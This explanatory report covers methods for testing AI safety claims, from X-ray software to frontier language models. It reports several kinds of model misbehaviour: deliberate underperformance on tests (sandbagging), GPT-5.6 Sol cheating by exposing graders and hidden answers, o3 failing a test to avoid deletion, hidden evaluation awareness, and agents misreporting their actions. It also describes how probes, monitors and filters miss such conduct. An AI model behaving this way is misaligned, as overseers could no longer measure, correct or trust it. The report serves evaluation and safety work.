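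| Adaptivity | Did the attackers know about the defence and design attacks for it? | The vendor ran a standard set of attacks, and no certificate supports the result |
| Attempts | How many tries did the attacker get at each image or task, and did one success count as a break? | The figure is for one try, but a real attacker could make thousands |
| Budget | How much time, computing power and expertise did the attackers have? | The success rate was still rising when the testers stopped |
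| Cost | How much accuracy did the defence lose on ordinary inputs, or how many harmless requests does it now refuse? | The software resists attacks on collapsed lungs because it flags almost every X-ray |

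## Assessing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour

The hospitals' X-ray software has one job, so the hospitals could write claims about how well it does that job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed task. It can draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain how to grow cells, and its developer cannot list everything people will ask of it. Safety claims about such a model are therefore usually about what it can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities).

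O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives examples of capability and propensity tests. Capability tests measure how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems, answer questions about making biological agents, or copy itself across the internet. Propensity tests measure whether a model resists being shut down, conceals important information, or tells users what they want to hear.

A model may be able to break into a network and never attempt it, or attempt it and fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a model can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will try. In a capability test, the assessor asks for the dangerous task outright and gives the model as much help as possible. In a propensity test, the assessor creates an opportunity to misbehave and watches whether the model takes it.

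Two outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. METR, a non-profit, concentrated on what the model could do, while Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own goals, than the models used for comparison. How reassuring this is depends on how safe those models are.

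### The steps of a capability test

A capability test starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do harm and how the model could help them. CSET recommends narrowing a broad concern to a specific outcome and then to something measurable. For example, the concern might be that a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. One possible outcome is that the model gives technically sound instructions, which an assessor can measure with questions on laboratory methods. Another is that the model improves the attacker's planning, and measuring this requires a study with people.

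The assessor then chooses tasks that represent the difficult stages of the scenario. These tasks are always substitutes, because nobody makes a real weapon to test a model. If the model fails at one essential stage, that supports a claim that it could not guide a novice through the whole process, unless the novice could get help with that stage elsewhere.

Assessors then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes train it further. They also prefer to test a version without the usual safeguards, because an attacker may find a way around them. The test format can also affect the results, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats.

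Finally, the assessor scores the attempts and compares them with what people can do. A model's score on biology questions is easier to interpret alongside an expert's score on the same questions. For the threat scenario, the most relevant comparison is usually between people who have the model and people who have only the internet. Researchers call a study that makes this comparison an uplift study.

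### When a low score shows inability

A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. The assessor may have used poor prompts, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore evidence of inability only if the assessor's attempts to elicit the ability were good enough to rule out both explanations.

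In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well assessors could detect models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. A second team, without the passwords, had to work out which models were underperforming.

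The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that were not. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so improvement after training did not reliably identify the sandbaggers. But an assessor who only wants to know the limit of a model's ability can use the score after training, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

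This method requires at least one correct answer to the dangerous task itself, because training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed part of the model's internal activity to match an honest reference. Across 11 password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. Weaker adjustments often recovered nothing, because the hidden performance returned only once the change passed a threshold. Even a diligent assessor who tried only weaker adjustments could have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

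Assessors often have little time for this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it received four and reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Assessors who report that a model cannot do something should state the time, tools, training and number of attempts behind that finding, because someone who puts in more effort may get a different result.

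### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring can matter as much as elicitation. METR summarises a model's ability at software work as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how consistently the model completes each one, and calculates the horizon from the results. Task length means the time a person would need, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours.

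In its June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

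| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

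METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it would normally report 11.3 hours. Fixing that rule in advance doesn't make the figure meaningful if the model rarely attempts the task as intended, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Quoting only the lowest figure would be the least cautious way to support a claim that the model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement provides little support for it.

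### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study run in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

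The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models had done very well on written biology tests, some better than experts, so the result is a good reason not to use such scores to measure what novices can achieve with a model's help.

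The trial by Hong and colleagues does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the actual rates were far lower. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to a model could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without one. On a standard two-sided calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

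Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

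The trial took place between June and August 2025, so it does not show how much GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model would help. Some of the obstacles it found could shrink. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, which a better model might not do, and 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph for advice. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

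The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals hindered participants less than they would hinder ordinary users. But the participants were novices with four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Another trial would be needed to support a claim about trained biologists, or about novices using a 2026 model.

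### Propensity tests and evaluation awareness

To test propensity, an assessor might give a model control of a fictional company's email, let it learn that the company plans to replace it, and count how often it tries to interfere. Three hundred runs without interference would support a claim that the model interferes less than 1% of the time, but only in scenarios like that one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure such results apply outside the settings tested.

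This difficulty is worse if the model can tell that the scenario is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and for each record asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The models' AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. Within each of the three closed-model families tested, the newest model scored highest.

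Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures do not measure how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being evaluated. Assessors can look for mentions of this in a model's written reasoning, but that probably misses many cases. O'Brien cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

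*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open models' written answers with their internal activity. At the best point in each model, the activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers did show awareness. It may also partly reflect differences in topic or style between the two sets of prompts, so it can't be taken as a measure of awareness alone.

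Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a study Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that a model can sandbag without being specially trained to, but not how often one would.

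*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its statements about being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

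Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the assessor will see misbehaviour in 2% of runs. Users will see it in 10% of comparable situations, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test. Running more tests would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

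One outside assessor declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the assessor considered the results unreliable. That was sensible, but the assessor would have had no such warning if the model had recognised the test without mentioning it.

### The case for evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better behavioural tests cannot solve this problem, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Yet governments increasingly ask for evidence about hidden objectives and loss of control. They reviewed 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks and found that the stronger claims usually depend on more access to the model than independent assessors have. They checked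 only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so the survey's details are less reliable than the main argument.

They do not reject behavioural tests in general, and their paper matches types of evidence to types of claim.

| Claim | Behavioural tests | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within a stated limit | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a given ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
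| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

For the last two claims, Seth and Sankarapu want developers who already give outsiders early access to models to add three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity and predicts something about it, such as whether an answer is deceptive.
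2. In activation patching, the assessor replaces or disables parts of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes, which helps to distinguish a cause from a mere correlation.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant signal appeared during that training.

An independent assessor would repeat the developer's analyses in a secure computing environment to keep the model's weights secret. A body that is not party to the contract would set minimum results in advance, including an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and the assessor would publish the outcome even if the check failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for probes and smaller-scale patching on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that running all three checks on the largest models is not yet practical.

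Evidence from inside a model can help when its text shows no sign of hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one way to test this. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the answer is always the same. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. If the model switches without mentioning the hint, a reader can't tell from the text that it contradicted its earlier belief, but a probe of its internal state might detect the contradiction.

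### What probes can miss

Probes are trained on labelled examples, which nobody has for an unknown objective. A probe for one kind of concealment may also fail on another. Le and colleagues found that the internal signal differed depending on whether models sandbagged because of prompts, further training on examples, or training by reward.

Probes also raise false alarms. *Position* (2026), a paper on the quality of evidence in research on misaligned models, tested existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods from models that were being sarcastic, playing a character, or translating a deceptive line they had been given. The probes often flagged these answers as deceptive. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a habit of using double negatives was enough to trigger false alarms.

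Even a very good probe would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite one that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a check of 100,000 responses would flag 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

Some misaligned models may also have no deception for a probe to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that ordinary safety training can push a model towards harmful behaviour that looks the same internally as good behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the related danger that a developer could train a model to produce the signals assessors look for. They hope that requiring three kinds of evidence to agree would make this harder.

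Their proposed trial is limited to claims that an assessor can check on new examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. This restriction is sensible, and the internal evidence might explain why the model refuses. But a claim about refusal is a claim about behaviour, so a more basic limitation is that a successful trial would still not establish that the model has no hidden objective.

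### How much behavioural tests can still show

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest if a model can hide a harmful objective perfectly. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, and that a harmless model always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden harmful objective would also always pass, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%. If the tests would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers it to about 5%, and if they would expose 95%, to about 0.6%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well current models can hide harmful objectives.

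So far, models seem to be rather bad at hiding misbehaviour. METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably also have been visible. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

This reassurance could disappear as models improve. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't check for this, because the assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

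Seth and Sankarapu say that if internal evidence proves unreliable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Developers could already make narrower claims, for example that a model tried to disable monitoring in fewer than 1% of runs of a specified set of scenarios, rather than that it has no hidden objectives. They could also report how often the model could tell those scenarios from real use.

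## Assessing the complete system in use

The hospitals' X-ray software passed its test, missing 12 of 400 collapsed lungs. But patients benefit only if the image reaches the software, the alert reaches a radiologist, and the radiologist reads it in time.

An assessor maps the components of this chain, sets up conditions close to real use, and runs cases through the whole chain. Testing components separately and reading the logs help explain any failures. The assessor also tests how well people oversee the system and plans how to monitor it after release.

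Singapore has published some of the most detailed advice on assessing complete AI systems in use. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on large language models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute adapted these guidelines in July 2026 and added advice on AI agents.

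### How 97% detection becomes 86%

In the invented example, the software is available 99% of the time, flags 97% of collapsed lungs, and has 90% of its alerts read in time. If these rates are independent, the share of cases that the system handles properly is

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

Of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, about 10 would have their X-rays during an outage. The software would miss about 30 of the remaining patients, and radiologists would read about 96 alerts too late. That leaves about 864 patients, or 86%, whose alerts would be read in time. The model passed the hospitals' test, but the complete system would have failed if the hospitals had also required 90% of cases to reach a radiologist in time.

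A perfect model would raise the share to only 89%. Halving the number of alerts that radiologists read late would raise it to 91%, so the hospitals would gain more from improving how staff respond to alerts than from buying better software.

The three rates may not be independent. The 99% is a share of hours, so if outages tend to happen when the hospitals are busiest, they affect more than 1% of patients. The 90% is a share of all alerts, including false ones, and the rate for real collapsed lungs could be different. The hospitals should also measure the final share directly, by following confirmed cases from the X-ray machine to the radiologist.

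### Mapping the system and reproducing real conditions

The assessor's map lists every component between the input and the final action, and what each one receives and passes on. For the X-ray software, the map runs from the X-ray machine through the hospital network and the model to the alert on the radiologist's screen. An application built on a language model typically has a filter on what users send, standing instructions called the system prompt, the model, a store of documents it can search, and a filter on its answers.

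Testers who know a system's components can also make a test harder to pass. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, describes how the testing firm Advai attacked CheckMate, a scam-checking service. Advai could refine its attacks because it knew how each step of the service passed its output to the next.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to reproduce the system's filters and tools, its connections to other services, and any memory of earlier sessions, since a chatbot that remembers past conversations may behave differently in its tenth session than in its first. Tools sometimes return garbled data or stop responding, so the test should include these faults. The hospitals could feed past X-rays into a copy of the installed system at the pace of a busy day, then cut the network link halfway through.

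A copy always differs from the real system in some way, so the assessor should record the known differences. Two teams can check whether the choice of environment affects the results by each building one independently and running the same tests in both.

### Testing from end to end and by component

In an end-to-end test, which IMDA calls output testing, the assessor gives the system realistic cases and judges only its output. For the X-ray system, the assessor submits images of known collapsed lungs and records how many reach a radiologist in time. If too few do, the assessor tests the components to find out why.

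Evaluators can test a component alone or compare the whole system's results with and without it. Testing a filter alone shows how many harmful prompts it catches, while switching it off in the full system shows what it adds to the other safeguards. If switching it off doesn't change the number of harmful answers, the filter may be broken, or something else may already be catching the same prompts.

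Component tests can be worthwhile even when the final answers look right. IMDA gives the example of an application that retrieves irrelevant documents but still answers a question correctly, perhaps by chance or because the model could answer without them. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* describes about 200 tests of a company's AI assistant that measured its search results and answers separately. The tests showed where the quality of the answers depended on the search, which helped the company adjust the search and the prompts.

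Unique's tests were part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organisations in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, which ran the pilot, chose not to see the test results. The published cases mostly describe what the testers learned about testing, so they are more useful as a guide to methods than as evidence that the applications were safe.

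One case shows why checking only final answers is not enough. Changi General Hospital in Singapore used a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and to recommend follow-up for each patient. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the testing firm SoftServe ran the application on about 100 past reports. SoftServe's scripts compared eight extracted facts, such as the number and size of polyps, with the correct facts recorded by specialists, and checked the recommendations against a coded version of the medical guidelines.

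Sometimes the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes. Several findings can lead to the same recommendation, so an error in one may not change it, but the same error could lead to the wrong follow-up for another patient.

The hospital wanted to use the application widely without staff checking every summary. By the rule of three, even 100 reports without an error would only have supported a claim that the error rate was below about 3%. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and mentions 1,000 as a possible number for predicting accuracy in use.

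Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests, and the Singapore guidance underestimates how large. IMDA repeats a claim from the pilot that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that failure rate, 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

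### Grading the answers

The X-ray software either flags a collapsed lung or does not, so a program can count its mistakes. Written answers are harder to grade. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and IMDA describe the strengths and weaknesses of the main grading methods in similar terms.

| Grader | Strengths | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as a script that checks for the right date | Cheap, and gives the same verdict every time | Rejects a correct answer in unexpected words, or misses a banned word with altered spelling |
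| Human experts | Most reliable on questions of meaning and context | Too slow and expensive for thousands of answers |
| Another language model acting as judge | Can grade free text in large numbers | May change its verdict between runs, prefer longer answers, or share the biases of the system under test |

Most testers in the pilot used language models as judges, and most also used human reviewers, often to check the automated grades. Relying on the judge alone can give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge catches 18 of them but also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 correct answers. It then reports 67 failures, more than three times the true number. If people review only the flagged answers, they can remove the false alarms but will not find the two errors the judge missed. They also need to review a random sample of the answers it passed.

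The definition of a good answer can cause errors that no grader will notice. The AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. An invented detail the source never mentions would fail the first definition and pass the second. Likewise, a score that gives every fact equal weight could rate a colonoscopy summary highly even if the number of polyps is wrong. Specialists should therefore help write the grading criteria as well as check the grades.

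The AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes two sets of automated tests of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot. In the first, the testing firm Guardrails AI generated about 100 conversations for each topic and used automated judges to check for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. The firm adjusted the judges three or four times to match criteria agreed with the airport, and people then reviewed a sample from every topic.

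The judge for invented facts split each answer into claims and looked for each one in the airport's knowledge base. This method is sensible but cannot catch a mistake in the knowledge base. Guardrails AI also based its test conversations on that knowledge base, so the test may have included too few questions about topics missing from it.

In the second set of tests, PRISM Eval sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured the average number of steps needed to get a harmful answer. The airport had to decide whether the result was good enough, since there is no accepted standard for public chatbots. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with ordinary language models, but those lack the airport's filters and documents, so the comparison was of limited use.

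### Judging what an agent does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Outcome measures record the result, for example whether a customer received the right refund. Trajectory measures record how the agent reached it, such as whether it chose the right tools and stayed within its permissions.

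The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends assessing both the outcome and the steps the agent took. An agent might issue the right refund after reading the records of a dozen other customers, which an outcome measure would miss. It might also do everything correctly and fail because the payment system was down.

How to grade an agent's steps depends on how much freedom it has. If a company requires a fixed procedure, the assessor can check whether the agent followed it in order. That check would unfairly penalise an agent that is free to choose its own route, so it makes more sense to check milestones and the final state of the systems it used, such as whether a file has the right contents. The assessor should also compare these results with the agent's own report, since an agent may say that it sent a refund when it did not.

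Small error rates add up over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that seems reliable at every step would therefore fail about two tasks in five. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

This calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. An agent will complete more than 60% of its tasks if it notices and corrects its mistakes, or if its errors are concentrated in a few tasks, leaving the rest free of errors. The assessor should measure the completion rate on full tasks and use the per-step rate to help explain it.

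### Reading the logs

Logs can show where a long task went wrong. If an agent leaks a customer's address, the logs may show whether the leak was in a message to an outside tool or in the final answer. A filter on the final answer would stop only the second kind of leak.

A developer has to build this record-keeping into the system. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) draws this lesson from a test of FinMate, which helps people investigate suspected money laundering. FinMate writes case summaries and answers questions by choosing among several tools. The testing firm Resaro checked 400 summaries, 100 of them based on deliberately corrupted data such as negative ages. It also sent FinMate 300 questions, some asking for information the user was not allowed to see, and traced the system's behaviour through its log files.

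Resaro had no production data from FinMate's clients, so it tested the system on artificial cases. These can reveal faults, but a good score on them would be weaker evidence of how FinMate would perform on a bank's own records. The AI Verify Foundation does not publish the scores.

Assessors should read the failures even when a system passes. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still be unsafe if the 1% of cases it gets wrong are dangerous. It suggests tightening the pass mark in that case, but also allows testers to relax it when failures do little harm, provided they document the evidence. If a system fails the original mark, it would be safer to report that failure and test the system again on new cases against the relaxed mark.

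### Layered safeguards

Developers often add several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. AskMax, for example, filters questions before the language model answers them and reviews the answers before travellers see them.

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, both filters will miss 1% of these requests (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If they miss the same requests, both will miss 10%, and the second filter adds no protection.

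The true figure is often in between, because some requests are hard for both filters. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are in a language that neither handles well. Each filter misses 55% of these and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. Even if the filters' failures are independent within each group, together they miss 3.25% of all harmful requests, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall. An attacker who discovers the weakness and uses only that language will get about 30% of requests past both filters.

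The assessor therefore has to send the same harmful requests through both filters and count how many get past both, because separate reports on each filter cannot provide this number. To find out why a request got through, IMDA suggests looking at the score each filter gave it. The filter may have failed to detect the danger at all, or it may have detected it but given a score just below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would help only in the second case.

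Adding filters also blocks more harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they will block almost 10%. Tests of layered safeguards should count these refusals too, as the tests of AskMax did.

### Testing human oversight

Twelve of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot had a human in the loop, a person who checks or approves what the system does. This human check is a safeguard and needs testing like any other. The assessor can measure whether people respond in time, catch the system's mistakes, and avoid overruling it when it is right.

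The hospitals can measure response times from their logs, but an average may hide dangerous delays during one shift. Suppose three-quarters of the alerts come during the day, when radiologists read 95% of them in time, and a quarter come at night, when they read only 75% in time. The average is 90%, as in the example, but at night the system would handle only about 72% of collapsed lungs properly if the other two rates stayed the same.

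The AI Verify Foundation recommends looking at where users ignore or overrule a system. This is a good way to choose cases for review, but it does not show whether the user or the system was right. In the LungIMPACT trial, some of the disputed X-rays came from patients who had cancer. If users never overrule a system, it may be performing well, or they may have stopped checking its output.

To tell these apart, an assessor can plant known errors in a test. The hospitals could give one group of radiologists past X-rays with the software's output, including some collapsed lungs it failed to flag, and give a similar group the same X-rays without the output. If the first group misses more of the unflagged collapsed lungs, the software is probably making them less careful. Using past X-rays avoids putting patients at risk, but radiologists who know they are being tested may concentrate more than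 they would at the end of a night shift.

The hospitals cannot assume that the software and radiologists miss different cases. If the software misses 3% of collapsed lungs and radiologists miss 10%, the two would both miss 0.3% of them only if their failures were independent. Small collapsed lungs are hard for both to detect, so the real figure is probably higher.

The design of the system can make checking easier. After the Changi General Hospital tests, the AI Verify Foundation suggested showing the source text beside each extracted fact so that a reviewer can compare them. It also suggested sending cases to a person when the model has low confidence in a fact. Sending those cases would help only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, which the assessor can test.

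### Keeping the test itself safe

A realistic test environment can cause harm if it is connected to live systems. If the hospitals' copy of the X-ray system is still connected to the live alert service, a test image could trigger an alert that takes a radiologist away from a patient. An agent under test might send real emails or move real money. During several evaluations in 2026, misconfigured environments let AI models reach the systems of real organisations.

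The Singapore AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to isolate the environment enough that tests cannot affect live systems or connected services. This can conflict with its advice to reproduce production conditions, because a system in real use needs working connections. Assessors can usually resolve the conflict by replacing outside services with imitations that respond the same way. They can also use artificial accounts and passwords that do not work anywhere else.

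The environment needs its own safety check before the first test. The assessor lists every connection that leads out of it, then tries from inside to reach addresses that should be blocked, because reading the network settings is not enough. During the test, someone should watch the outgoing traffic and be able to stop the system immediately. The assessor should repeat the check whenever anyone adds a tool or changes the network, since either could open a new way out.

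This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where assessors often switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to attack something. The isolation of the test environment may then be the only protection left.

### Monitoring and reassessment

Tests before release measure the system as it was at the time. Once it is in use, the hospitals should track how often the software is unavailable, what share of X-rays it flags on each machine, and how long radiologists take to read its alerts. They should decide in advance which changes in these figures will trigger an investigation.

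The share of X-rays flagged is useful because it is available immediately, without a confirmed diagnosis. It would have quickly revealed a problem like the fourfold jump in mammogram recalls. But the share can stay the same while the software gets worse, if the software flags more healthy patients and misses more sick ones. The hospitals therefore also need to count misses, which they can do because radiologists still read the unflagged X-rays. This count will leave out any collapsed lung that both the software and the radiologist missed.

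IMDA recommends reviewing the application on a schedule with a small selection of the original tests, and repeating the tests after a significant change to the application. A small selection can catch a sudden breakdown but not a modest decline. In a review of 50 collapsed lungs, a model that misses 3% would miss one or two on average, and a model that misses 6% would miss three. That difference could easily be due to chance. The hospitals should also keep some unseen cases for later reviews.

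The owner of a system may not know that part of it has changed, especially if it relies on a model that another company runs and updates. Contracts should require suppliers to give notice. For the X-ray system, these changes should trigger reassessment:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or cut-off | The model on unseen cases, then the whole system |
| New X-ray machine or image-processing upgrade | The model on images from that machine, before anyone relies on its flags |
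| Another hospital joins | The model on that hospital's cases, delivery of alerts, and staff response times |
| Change to the network or alert screen | Delivery of alerts from end to end, including during a fault |
| New shift pattern or on-call rules | Response times on each shift |
| New kind of failure reported by staff | The system on added cases of that kind |
| Flags, outages or late responses beyond the limits set in advance | The component at fault, then the whole system |

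## How developers' safety claims compare with independent results

The invented hospitals measured the X-ray software's miss rate on their own patients. Many buyers instead rely on the developer's figure, which outsiders only sometimes check. The cases of four American companies show how such checks can turn out, although the evidence differs in strength. Hospital researchers have measured how well Epic Systems' model works. The other three companies, Workado, Evolv Technologies and Pieces Technologies, settled with regulators without admitting wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC (the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising) files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, according to its announcement of the Evolv case.

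### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside studies with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

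*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the data were part of the problem. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a patient a high score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. This resembles the leakage in the study that predicted high blood pressure from patients' drugs. Epic had also compared the scores with labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

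Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and calculated the AUC in several ways.

| What the researchers counted | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
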